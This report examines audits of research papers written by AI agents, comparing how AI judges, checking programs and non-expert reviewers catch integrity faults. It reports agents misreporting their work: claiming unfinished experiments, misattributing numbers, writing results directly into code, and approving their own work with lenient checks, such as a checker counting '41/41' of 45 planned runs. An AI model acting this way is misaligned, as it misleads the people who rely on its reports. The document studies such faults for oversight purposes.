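When Lee and colleagues lowered the bar for passing to 90% of the integrity questions, 31 papers passed instead of 21. The six agents with no passing papers still had none, so a single mistake per paper does not explain their failures.

The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Fifteen misreported the results of a baseline, and two presented results that the agent had written into the code rather than computed.

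The faults varied in severity. *Beyond fabrication*, a re-analysis of the judge's verdicts, gives typical examples. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. A third described a physical model with a term that the final simulation left out. The missing seed might hardly change a result, but the missing term could mean that the simulation tested a different model from the one described.

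Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete, and it did not reach all its scientific goals. In 128 papers, required files or records, such as plans dated before the experiments and lists of failed attempts, were missing or inadequate. Twelve papers met at least 90% of their scientific conditions.

A paper can miss its scientific goal without being dishonest. A scientist asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a working method for predicting how atoms interact. Sol developed a method but found that it did worse than the existing one on all three additional metals. After many attempts to improve it, Sol acknowledged the shortfall and made it the focus of the paper. The paper didn't deliver what the scientist had asked for, but non-experts would have been right to approve its claims if it reported the failure accurately.

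### The checker that counted 41 of 41

Agents often approved their own work after checking something easier than what the task required. Claude Fable 5, for example, was looking for a better kernel, a function that weights the terms of an integral in a quantum algorithm. It planned to test four families of kernels at two resolutions, dividing the integral into 64 points and then into 128. But the script that launched the experiments listed only the 128-point runs, so the four 64-point runs never started.

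Fable 5 then wrote a program to check whether all the experiments had finished, but the program took its list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. It found results for all 41 runs on that list and reported "41/41". The plan had 45 runs, so the correct count was 41 of 45. The agent still relied on the program in later reviews.

Suppose the finished paper claims that the agent completed all planned experiments. A non-expert given the checking program's report as evidence will see 41 of 41 and answer "supported", but one given the original plan and the folder of results can find the four missing runs by counting. The fault therefore counts as caught from the record, but only if somebody links the claim to the plan. An agent that supplied its own links between claims and evidence would probably have linked this claim to the report.

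Claude Opus 4.8 made a simpler mistake in a chemistry paper, which it declared fully verified although the text described 27 features and the table listed only 17. Its automatic checks covered typesetting errors and leftover words such as "placeholder", so they could not detect the missing features. The agent noticed the gap more than 500 steps later and added the ten features. A non-expert with the sentence and the table could have caught the mistake by counting rows.

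Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 runs, using Claude Opus 5 for the first pass, and found such lenient checking in 58. None of the runs came from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so lenient checking may be less common among the best agents.

### Questions a non-expert could answer

The failure rates below come from *Beyond fabrication*, which breaks down the 2,376 integrity verdicts by kind of question. The last column is an inference about what a non-expert with the relevant files would catch.

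| What the question asks | Failure rate | Could a non-expert answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper describe what the code does? | 52% | For settings and simple steps, but often not for formulas |
| Do the reported numbers come from the right results? | 38% | Usually, if the result files have clear labels |
| Does the paper disclose changes to parts that had to stay fixed? | 32% | For listed settings, but not for subtle changes to a method |
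| Did the agent follow the plan it wrote beforehand? | 27% | Usually, by comparing the plan with the paper and logs |
| Did the agent run what the paper says it ran? | 26% | Usually, from the logs |
| Does the paper report baselines honestly? | 8% | The numbers, but not whether the comparison is fair |
| Does the paper leave out unfavorable results? | 5% | Only with a list of all the runs |
| Did the agent write results directly into the code? | 1% | In simple code |

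Non-experts could answer many of the questions that papers failed most often. They could compare 400 rounds of training with 320, or ten seeds with nine, without knowing what the program learns. The missing term in the physical model would be harder to catch. A checker might find a variable with the right name and approve the claim without noticing that the final simulation never uses that variable.

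The low failure rate for leaving out results does not prove that the agents rarely did so, because the judge could find a discarded run only if some trace of it remained. In tests by Luo and colleagues, an AI auditor with access to logs and code still missed a third of the cases of post-hoc selection.

The rates also don't show how many papers non-experts would have flagged. They need to recognize only one of a paper's faults to flag it, so they could probably have flagged many of the 114. But they could flag a paper for a missing seed without understanding its most serious fault.

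### Questions a non-expert would not think to ask

The scientists' edits show how much expertise went into the questions. In the plasma physics task, the draft asked whether the paper reported all seeds. The scientist changed this to random number seeds, because a "seed" in that field can also be a laser beam. A non-expert could easily have looked up the wrong kind. The same scientist warned that if the simulated region is too small, noise drowns out the signal and the result is invalid. A non-expert would see a simulation that ran without errors and have no reason to ask about the size of the region.

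In a study of color perception, the draft compared the scientist's hypothesis with only one alternative. The edited version required five alternatives and a comparison with whichever performed best. A non-expert can check this requirement by counting the alternatives in the table and finding the one with the best score. Without the requirement, a paper could truthfully report an easy comparison, and ordinary claim-by-claim review would miss the fault because no claim covers it.

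Other edits added checks that sound like common sense but were missing from the draft. One agent's task was to find conditions under which a physics simulation fails, and to repair it. The only check in the draft was whether the repaired program worked where it had failed before. The scientist added a question about whether it still worked where it had previously succeeded. Careful non-experts might have thought of this question, especially those with software experience.

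Some drafts were too strict. For the plasma task, the draft treated any change to the planned simulations as a possible attempt to make the result look cleaner. The scientist allowed agents to add simulations near the boundary they were looking for, but not to remove unfavorable ones. A non-expert who applied the original rule would have objected to good scientific practice.

There were nearly 80 questions for each of 15 tasks, so most of the AI's questions probably went unchanged, and some edits only altered the wording. This might suggest that a non-expert could write adequate questions with the help of a language model, though Claude Opus 5 already had the scientist's idea and conditions for success, and no one tested how good its questions would have been without them.

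The experts' questions did not anticipate every criticism. Lee and colleagues later gave the scientists anonymous follow-ups that three of the agents had written to their papers, and asked for criticisms. The scientists named 133 major weaknesses. The questions covered 125 of these, and the judge agreed with the scientist on 104 (78% of the 133). The scientists also made 73 criticisms when they compared the follow-ups with their own papers in quality and impact. The questions covered 55 of these, and the judge agreed on 35 (48% of the 73).

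In one disagreement, the judge praised a materials science paper's discussion of earlier work because it compared the new method with several existing ones. The scientist objected that these comparisons did not explain why the new method took the form it did. A non-expert would probably have made the same mistake as the judge, since the comparisons are easier to notice than the missing reasoning.

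This test measured how often the judge missed a criticism, but not how often it raised a false one. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a follow-up had met its goal. This is the test's least informative result, because the judge rejected every paper it saw and so would have agreed with any negative judgment.

### A second judge passed twice as many papers

*Beyond fabrication* reports that the judge's four readings of each paper led to different integrity verdicts in only 11 of 135 cases. But the judge could have made the same mistake in all four readings. It was also grading its own papers and those of its competitors, which could have biased its verdicts.

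The re-analysis, by a team from universities in Jordan and the United States, therefore used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge 30 of the papers with the same questions. Claude passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

The two judges gave the same answer to 81% of the integrity questions. Under the weakest-link rule, one different answer can change a paper's verdict, so these disagreements lead to large differences in the verdicts on whole papers. If the second judge's verdicts were typical of all 135 papers, roughly 85 would fail instead of 114. That is a crude estimate from a small sample, but most papers would still fail.

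Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so self-judging alone does not explain GPT-6 Astra's success. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra toward every developer's agents. The difference was largest for agents from its own developer, Anthropic, though that extra leniency could be due to chance. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, and Claude Opus 5.5 read most papers only once.

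Nobody checked by hand which judge was right where they disagreed, so the figure of 114 is one judge's count under a strict rule, and some of those papers may have been honest. The researchers did check a sample of individual numbers by hand, and most of the unsupported ones were in the files but misattributed.

Non-expert reviewers would have the same problem on a larger scale because even rare wrong objections add up when many people each check one claim. Having several people answer each question, as Lee and colleagues did with repeated readings, would reduce random errors but not mistakes that most non-experts share.

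### Two audits with fewer questions

An earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (2025), gave agents more freedom by letting them choose their own machine learning ideas and write full papers. AI reviewers scored the papers for qualities such as clarity, novelty and soundness. According to Lee and colleagues, MLR-Bench found invented or invalid results in about 80% of the tasks given to coding agents.

That figure is close to the 84% of papers that failed on integrity in 2026, but the two are not comparable because the later study asked many detailed questions and counted even small mismatches. The similarity does not show that agents failed to improve. Agents in the same study ranged from no passes to 11 of 15, which suggests that the choice of agent matters a great deal.

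The audit in *ScientistOne*, from May 2026, applied just four checks to 15 papers from each of five systems:

- **Score:** Does the submitted program reproduce the score in the paper?
- **Rules:** Does the program solve the task without exploiting the scoring?
- **References:** Do the cited works exist?
- **Method:** Does the paper describe the algorithm in the code?

The researchers, who work at Google, built one of the five systems they tested, which is also called ScientistOne. It came first or tied for first on every check. Its scores were reproducible in all 12 papers for which this could be tested, all 337 of its references were real, and 14 of its 15 papers described the right algorithm. The four rivals' scores were reproducible in five to 11 of 12 papers each, and three to 12 of each rival's 15 papers described the right algorithm. One rival, DeepScientist, invented 42 of its 201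 references.

These comparisons need caution because the Google researchers had to adapt the rival systems to tasks they were not designed for. They rewrote instructions for Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 in 14 places and attribute most of its rule violations to the poor fit. They advise against comparing it with the others on rules and method.

People confirmed every fault that the first three checks flagged, but did not look systematically for faults that the checks missed. The checks missed at least one fault in ScientistOne's own work. The task was to arrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. Three of the systems wrote programs that cheated by moving values into the wrong columns. The scoring program did not detect this because it checked only the number of rows and the total number of characters. AI judges voted on each case, and a majority recognized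 the trick in only one of the three. Only one judge in five flagged ScientistOne's version, so the official count for that system remained zero.

A non-expert could have caught this fault by comparing the before and after versions of the table in the record, because anyone can see that a price doesn't belong in a column of names. But the checker would need a claim such as "every value stays in its column", since checking a claim about the score would lead them only to the score, which was correct.

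The other three checks would suit non-experts to different degrees. Checking that a cited work exists takes no expertise, but it requires searching outside the paper and its record. Comparing scores is easy once somebody has run the program. One paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, an error that a checker with the scoring rules would notice at once.

Whether a checker catches the error again depends on the evidence chosen. A paper by AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted program had scored 22.79. The higher number came from a side experiment on a variant of the method. A checker with the result file for the submitted program would catch the misattributed number, but one with a summary of all the experiments might find 25.39 there and approve it.

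Of 13 papers whose scores did not match a fresh run on the same scale, nine were off by less than about 5%. A gap that small could be chance in any one paper, but the researchers report that these gaps consistently favored the paper. A non-expert checking a single paper could not see that pattern.

Checking the method can require much more knowledge. One paper described a compact way of encoding conflicts between database operations, but its program used an ordinary Python structure. Many non-experts would not know whether the two were equivalent. The one method fault in ScientistOne's papers was more obvious, because the paper claimed that a language model guided the search for solutions but the program never called one. A non-expert who can read simple code could catch that from the record.

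### The missing human comparison

No human team attempted the 15 follow-ups in *Into the Unknown*, and neither that study nor *ScientistOne* audited human-written papers the same way. So the results don't show how much more often AI agents make these errors than people do.

The best-known figures on human errors come from psychology. *Beyond fabrication* cites a 2016 study by Nuijten and colleagues, who used a program called statcheck to recalculate about 250,000 p-values. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. About half of the papers they checked contained at least one p-value that did not match the other statistics reported with it. That is a high rate for a single kind of error, but many of the errors may have been minor. Psychology papers also report results differently from machine-learning papers.

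These studies give no comparable error rate for human-written machine-learning papers. *Beyond fabrication* cites research showing that published AI results often can't be regenerated from the information provided, but that research measures what researchers leave out, not how often their papers contradict their code. Such contradictions do occur in human-written papers. For example, the code for the paper on MMD-FUSE did not use the temperature stated in the paper.

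Many papers by humans would also fail under a rule that allows no failures. Suppose a careful team passes each of 18 integrity questions 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would fail the integrity check on about 42% of its papers. The team would probably do even worse on the required files, since few researchers keep a dated plan and a record of every abandoned attempt unless asked.

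Lee and colleagues already had the material for a partial comparison. They gave the agents the code and data behind the original papers, so a judge could have checked whether those papers matched their code. Judging logs fairly would be harder, because the scientists had not known that anyone would check them.

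## Two audits that checked AI-written research claim by claim

An AI judge produced the failure rates for the 135 follow-up papers. *Beyond fabrication* also reports what two people found when they checked individual numbers in a sample of 18 of those papers against the agents' files. Their audit, from October 2026, closely resembles a full-record review. In a broader audit from 2025, scientists judged both the numbers and the interpretations in reports by an AI system called Kosmos. Neither audit recruited non-experts, but both checked one small claim at a time, so they show what such checks find and how much knowledge they require.

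### Labeling 256 numbers

A program first picked out the numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. One of the 18 papers had none. The program skipped whole numbers because most of them are counts, labels or years. The audit therefore could not catch wrong counts, such as the overstated number of training rounds in one of the 135 papers.

For each number, the annotator (the person assigning the labels) saw the surrounding sentence or table cell with the number highlighted. Below it were the three entries from the agent's result files that the program considered the best matches, each with its value, its file and a description such as a column heading. The annotators could also open other files. They chose one of four labels:

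| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value appears only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting and not a result, or the program picked it out by mistake | 45 |

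Without the last group, 211 results remain. Of these, 53 lacked proper support, 47 because the numbers were misattributed and six because they had no source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After the researchers corrected for this, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported results. The corrected figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all such results in the papers lacked support.

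The six numbers without a source were not necessarily invented. Some come from earlier publications, and the agents may have calculated others while writing and not saved them. A few have no plausible source.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

The misattributed numbers fall into recurring patterns. Each of these examples comes from the labeled sample:

| Pattern | What the paper reports | Where the number comes from |
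|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 in a test of the proposed method | The standard deviation (the spread) of the errors in a different experiment |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method, where 1 is perfect | A run of the baseline |
| Wrong average | An average error over three random seeds | The error for a single seed, or a different kind of error |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control experiment with raw input | A version of the experiment that did not use raw input |
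| Unrelated line | A factor of 1.57 for the extra operations in a quantum program | A log line showing that one step took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting reported as a result | A result of 0.1000 for one part of a network | A value in a configuration file |

None of these numbers would look wrong to a reviewer who saw only the paper. Non-experts could recognize most of the errors if they were shown the right entries from the record. They don't need to understand quantum computing to see that a number reported as a factor is a time in seconds, or that a file named after the baseline does not describe the new method. These faults therefore count as caught from the record.

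Some labels would still confuse non-experts. The wrong statistic comes from an entry called "rel_l2_std", a name that helps only readers who know that "std" means standard deviation. A reader unfamiliar with relative error might also accept an absolute error in its place. A short glossary would solve many of these problems, but someone who knows the files would have to write it.

### Why finding the number is not enough

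Searching the result files for each number is the obvious check, but it would miss most of the errors in this audit. The search found matches for 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, and for 50 of the 53 over both samples. It can't detect misattributed numbers because they are, by definition, somewhere in the files. At least three of the six numbers without a source must also have matched something by coincidence.

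Coincidental matches are common because an agent's files can contain thousands of numbers. Suppose a paper reports an invented accuracy of 0.847, and the files contain 5,000 unrelated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. About one score in 1,000 rounds to 0.847, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (999/1000)^5000, or 99.3%. The researchers tested this on real files by changing the reported numbers slightly, and they found 88% of the wrong numbers in the files.

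A non-expert given a folder of results and a search box would therefore approve almost any number. To do better, the reviewer has to read the description beside each match and compare it with the sentence in the paper.

### A program that compares descriptions

The researchers automated this comparison without using a language model. Their checker first lists every number in the result files, along with the file name and the number's label, column heading or log line. It ignores the paper's text and the agent's code and notes, because a number written there may not have come from an experiment.

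For each number in the paper, the checker finds the entries that round to the same value. It sets aside entries from long lists of raw data, since a paper's main results rarely come from there. It then gives each remaining entry a context score, which measures how many words the two descriptions share:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words attached to the entry. The numerator is the number of words in both sets, and |C ∪ E| is the number of words in at least one. For example, if C has eight words, E has six and they share three, there are 11 different words, and the score is 3 / (√11 × √8), or 0.32. If they share only one word, the score falls to 0.10, which is below the checker's minimum of 0.12. The division stops an entry with a long, general description from scoring well just because it contains many words.

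A wrong number can still get a good score if the files contain many similar results with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the comparison with up to ten decoys, which keep the paper's description but change the number slightly. It raises and lowers the last digit by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the decoys for 0.8749 run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. With ten decoys, it then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

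and approves the number only if p is at most 0.1. If no decoy does as well as the real number, p is 1/11, or 0.09. A single decoy that does as well raises it to 0.18, and the number fails.

One paper gave a value of 0.8749 bits for "half-chain entropy", a quantity from quantum physics. Two entries in the files rounded to that value. The better match was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker approved the number. The annotators also labeled the number traceable. A non-expert could have made the same match without knowing what half-chain entropy is.

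Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. This value matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring match was a setting in the configuration file. Its score of 0.11 was just below the threshold, so the checker did not approve the number. The annotators labeled it as coming from the wrong source. A simple search would have found far more matches for this number than for the correct one.

The researchers chose the threshold before anyone had labeled the numbers, so they could not have tuned it to the labels. The checker approved 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had labeled 78 of those traceable. It wrongly approved the other seven, which were among the 53 unsupported numbers.

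The decoys made little difference to this accuracy. Without them, the checker would have approved 103 results, of which 95 were traceable. They mainly protect against invented numbers. Using the context score alone, the checker approved 18.9% of a separate set of altered numbers, but with the decoy test it approved only 1.3%.

The checker is much less useful for finding faults. It did not approve 126 results, but 80 of those were traceable, so treating a missing approval as a "contradicted" verdict would be wrong more often than right. A traceable result can score lower when, for example, its sentence reports several numbers, because many of the words have nothing to do with that result.

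### An AI verifier with the same evidence

The researchers also gave the task to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It received the annotators' written guide, the highlighted passage and the same three entries, but it could not open other files. It accepted 150 of the 158 traceable numbers and 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. All 19 were misattributed.

The AI verifier rejected 42 results, and 34 of those rejections were right. It is therefore better for deciding which numbers to question, but the checker approved fewer unsupported numbers. In a set of 129 results that the researchers had not used to adjust any method, 51 of the 52 numbers that both programs approved were traceable.

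The verifier accepted 40% of the misattributed numbers, even though it had the same guide as the annotators and at least one matching entry for nearly every number. Non-experts could make the same mistake when an entry has the right value and a plausible label, although people and language models don't always make the same mistakes. The researchers recommend asking which run produced a number, which a reviewer can't answer just by finding the number. A review could require each checker to name the run before giving a verdict.

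### How close the annotators were to non-experts

Both annotators belonged to the research team. The second, a coauthor who had not taken part in the first round of labeling, prepared by reading a guide with three examples. The first annotator was present while the second worked but did not comment on any number.

The researchers do not name the annotators or describe their training. Al-Ahliyya Amman University's staff pages *Dr. Omar Horani* and *Prof. Dr. Mou'ath Hourani* list two of the four coauthors as an assistant professor of business analytics and a professor of software engineering. If people with such backgrounds did the labeling, they probably had no research experience in fields such as plasma physics or quantum computing, like the non-experts in the hypothetical review.

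In other respects they had a large advantage over non-expert reviewers. They were used to working with data or software, and they were studying how agents misreport results. The first annotator also labeled every number in the sample, whereas a non-expert would see a single claim.

Both annotators labeled the same 48 numbers independently and chose the same label for 45 of them, or 94%. Two people who picked labels at random would also agree some of the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

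kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Given how often each annotator used each label, they would have agreed on about 43% of the numbers by chance. The kappa was therefore (0.94 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or 0.89, which is very high.

The first annotator had revised four labels before the researchers calculated that figure, because a review with an AI assistant had shown that they broke the written rules. The second annotator had already chosen the correct label in all four cases, so the revisions were probably justified. Without the revisions, the annotators agreed on 41 of 48 numbers and the kappa was 0.75, which is a better guide to how well two people would agree without such a review.

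The first annotator was less consistent over time. When the annotator relabeled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 labels (75%) stayed the same. On the simpler question of whether a number was traceable, 17 of the 20 answers stayed the same. Every change was toward "wrong source", so the annotator had probably missed some misattributed numbers the first time and become stricter with practice.

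Twenty numbers are too few for a precise estimate, but the direction of the changes matters for review by non-experts. If people learn to spot misattributed numbers by checking many of them, reviewers who each check only one claim won't learn to do it. Giving each reviewer a few practice examples with known answers, then 20 numbers from different papers, might work better.

### Too many numbers to check

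The researchers also ran their checker on all the papers it could process. It found 14,577 suitable numbers in 99 papers, an average of 147 per paper. Checking them all at fifteen minutes each would take 37 hours per paper, so human reviewers would have to choose which ones to check.

The choice of which numbers to check can change the verdict. On average, the checker approved 63% of the numbers in papers by GPT-5.6 Sol but only 14% in papers by Claude Opus 5.5. The AI judge from the original study had rated the two agents almost equally on integrity, but it had asked only two or three questions per paper about where numbers came from, mostly about the main results.

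One possible explanation is that Claude Opus 5.5 reported its main results correctly and was less careful with the rest. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis. They read 14 of the model's unapproved numbers and found that some were traceable but in crowded sentences, while others were in no file. If the hypothesis is right, a review limited to a paper's main claims would miss most of this agent's unsupported numbers, though these would also matter least to the conclusions.

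### A traceable number from the wrong experiment

A number can come from the run that the paper names and still be worthless because the program did not do what the paper describes. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) looked for such cases with a coding agent that compared 6,978 claims in 144 AI-written papers with the accompanying code and reran experiments where necessary.

The agent confirmed 50.0% of the claims and could not settle 28.8%. The other 21.2% contradicted the code, data or results. Chen and colleagues call all of these fabrications, even when the cause was an ordinary programming error. Most of them, 16.8% of all claims, described an experiment that differed from the one actually run. Another 3.0% reported results that did not match the actual ones, and 1.4% involved the wrong data.

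One paper reported that a method succeeded in 85.5% of attempts, but the script that was supposed to measure success added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. Someone who traced the 85.5% to the script's output would find it there and answer "supported". A non-expert who also had the script could notice that it never counts successes. This fault counts as caught from the record only if the evidence includes the code as well as the results.

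Simulated or prewritten values of this kind accounted for 45% of the mismatched experiments. In another 24%, the program calculated a formula or metric incorrectly. Non-experts would miss many of these errors because they would have to know the correct formula and recognize the mistake in the code.

Six AI researchers checked the 144 mismatches the agent had reported in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142. They did not look for mismatches the agent had missed, so the true rate may be higher. At Agents4Science, the conference for AI-driven research, 16 of 27 accepted papers contained at least one mismatch, as did 22 of 27 rejected ones. The AI reviewers, which relied mainly on the text, had missed more than 85% of the mismatches in these papers.

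### 102 statements from Kosmos

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, mainly works in fields such as biology and materials science. Scientists give it a dataset and a question. According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), the system then spends up to 12 hours analyzing the data and reading about 1,500 publications. It writes short reports in which every statement cites either a publication or a notebook (a file that contains code and its output).

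The company extracted 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists with relevant expertise to judge them. They did three kinds of check:

| Kind of statement | How the scientists checked it | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | They analyzed the same data themselves | 85.5% |
| Literature | They searched for publications that supported or contradicted it | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | They judged whether it followed from the report and a summary of the context, which they were told to assume was correct | 57.9% |

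Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate, including 47 of 55 about data, 23 of 28 about the literature, and 11 of 19 interpretations. With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

Edison Scientific arranged the evaluation itself. Its employee Jon Laurent coordinated the human evaluation, according to the company's announcement in *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025). Mitchener and colleagues describe the scientists as independent, but they also list ten coauthors who evaluated Kosmos's output, including four who had supplied datasets and one who supervised the project at Edison. They do not say whether any of the ten judged the 102 statements.

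The scientists could at first answer "unsure". If a statement was unclear, the company clarified it or added information and asked for a definite answer. This is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, but it may have made some statements look better than they were in the original report.

### Repeating an analysis and reading its record

The scientists were not allowed to use Kosmos's own code or citations as evidence, so they had to do a new analysis or search the literature. This was much harder than the task of the annotators who traced numbers to files.

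One statement concerned mice whose brain cells researchers had activated while keeping the animals warm. Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between a group of fats and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. A scientist repeated the analysis and found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice.

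A non-expert who compared the statement with Kosmos's notebook would probably have found the same strong correlation and approved it. To catch the error from the record, the checker would have to compare the values in the notebook with the original data for each mouse. That takes patience more than expertise, but no one would think to do it from reading the claim about a correlation. So the 14.5% of data statements that the scientists rejected can't be used to estimate what non-experts would find.

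Checking statements about the literature would be easier for a non-expert than it was for the scientists, because every statement comes with a citation. But reading the cited paper may not be enough. Kosmos wrote that carnosine has specialized roles in the cell membrane, including removing certain harmful molecules. The scientist agreed that carnosine binds metals, but objected that it dissolves in water and mainly removes a different type of molecule. A checker without training in biochemistry could easily find a passage about carnosine and harmful molecules and overlook the difference.

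### Where the interpretations failed

Some interpretations can be checked with careful reasoning alone. In the same mouse study, two groups had the same brain cells activated, but only one group was allowed to cool down. Kosmos inferred that a difference between the groups reflected temperature, not just the activation. The scientist agreed, and a non-expert with a description of the two groups could have followed the argument.

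In another interpretation, Kosmos concluded that the cooled mice's cell membranes had changed in a way that might help protect the brain in the cold. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fats in these mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. The scientist rejected the interpretation, partly because the difference might be too small to matter. The untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ significantly from either group.

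A non-expert could see that one percentage point is a small difference and that the untreated mice do not fit the explanation well. But it takes a biologist to judge how much a membrane has to change before it works differently. A careful non-expert would have to answer "cannot tell", so the fault counts as missed for lack of expertise.

The 57.9% figure measures how often Kosmos was right, not how reliably people can check its statements. Mitchener and colleagues report no rate of agreement between scientists on the same statement, so the audit does not prove that interpretations are harder to judge than data. The examples suggest they are, because the scientists relied on knowledge that was in neither the report nor the dataset. If so, Kosmos makes the most errors in the statements non-experts are least able to judge.

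The score for interpretations, though low, may still be too high, because the scientists had to assume the context was correct. If each interpretation depended on one data result, and the two kinds of error were independent, about half of the interpretations (0.855 × 0.579) would both rest on a correct result and follow from it. Splitting the work between two people could hide this, since one would approve the reasoning while the other rejected the result it depends on. Whoever combines the verdicts would need to know which claims depend on which.

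The weakest-link rule would also help little with these reports. A discovery that Kosmos describes contains about 25 claims. If each claim independently had a 79.4% chance of being accurate, all 25 would be accurate only 0.3% of the time. The rule would flag nearly every discovery, including those whose main finding was correct. A useful review would have to separate errors that undermine the finding from those that don't, which again takes expertise.

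The scientists judged the statements that Kosmos made, but not its choice of analyses. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Rodriques and Hinks add that Kosmos often pursues significant but trivial findings, and that the company often runs it several times on the same question to see the different directions it takes. If a scientist did the same and published only the most striking report, claim-by-claim review would miss this post-hoc selection.

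## Two agent papers graded by researchers who had studied the same questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues asked researchers to grade two AI-written papers on questions the researchers had studied for months. These graders could therefore judge the choices behind the papers, whereas the scientists who checked Kosmos's statements did not judge its choice of analyses. The graders rejected both papers, although Kirgis and colleagues found no invented or misrepresented results in either.

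### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They take the central question of an unpublished paper, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or have learned it in training, because nobody has published it.

They see this as a complement to blind peer review, which is erratic. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first one accepted. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

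One question, about the personas of language models (their stable patterns of behavior), came from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Training a model further on cheerful text, for example, changes its weights, the numbers inside the network. The team asked whether such changes could serve as directions in a "trait space" and be used to measure, control and combine traits.

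The other question came from Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto and colleagues. It concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables. For example, such a model can take a table of past patients with known diagnoses and predict the diagnoses of new patients without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, its accuracy may drop without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that reacts to harmful changes in the data and ignores harmless ones. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data and use something specific to this kind of model.

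### Six days and two rejections

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that lets a model use a computer and work through a long task). Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits and web access. The researchers fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no hints about the research.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The literature reviews impressed the graders, and some of the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. Even so, Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject, and David Africa of the UK institute gave the personas paper 2, a reject. Nguyen was certain of the verdict and Africa was confident.

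Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, over the limit of nine, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. The personas paper had no charts in its main text, whereas the human authors' paper had 15. Anyone with a checklist could catch these faults, but neither fault makes any claim false.

The scientific problems began early. The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It stopped after five hours because the first method had produced some positive results. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. It argued that the requested kind of alarm could not exist and wrote a paper about that negative result. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

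Claim-by-claim review would miss the failure to abandon a dead end and start again, because no claim covers it. A checker could see from the logs how the time was spent, but would have to know that five hours was too short.

### A conclusion split into four claims

The TabPFN paper's central conclusion was that signals from inside the model offer no advantage for the alarm. Nguyen called the step from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap", and summarized the reasoning as "these 4 things i tried didn't work so it's not possible". Nguyen also wrote that, in their experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so the experimental results were probably right even though the conclusion did not follow from them.

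The expert's review and the AI reviews make it possible to reconstruct the argument as four claims.

*The agent tested six signals from inside the model.* A checker with the code and result files could count them and answer "supported".

*None of the six did better than methods that ignore the model's internals.* The checker would compare scores in a table and approve this claim too.

*The tests used real tables from a public collection.* This is also true, but the agent made most of the changes to the data artificially, and only a final set of experiments used data that had changed naturally. A specialist would ask whether the artificial changes resembled the ones that cause trouble in practice.

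A non-expert could object to the claim that *no signal from inside the model gives an advantage*, because six failures do not rule out a seventh attempt that works. This objection takes only everyday logic, so the unsupported conclusion counts as caught from the paper, provided that the list of claims includes it in this general form.

If the agent had corrected the sentence to say that none of the six signals helped, all four claims would be supported, but the paper would still be weak evidence about what is possible. Its value would depend on whether the agent had chosen promising signals, used realistic data and run a large enough experiment. A non-expert can't judge any of these, so faults in them count as missed for lack of expertise.

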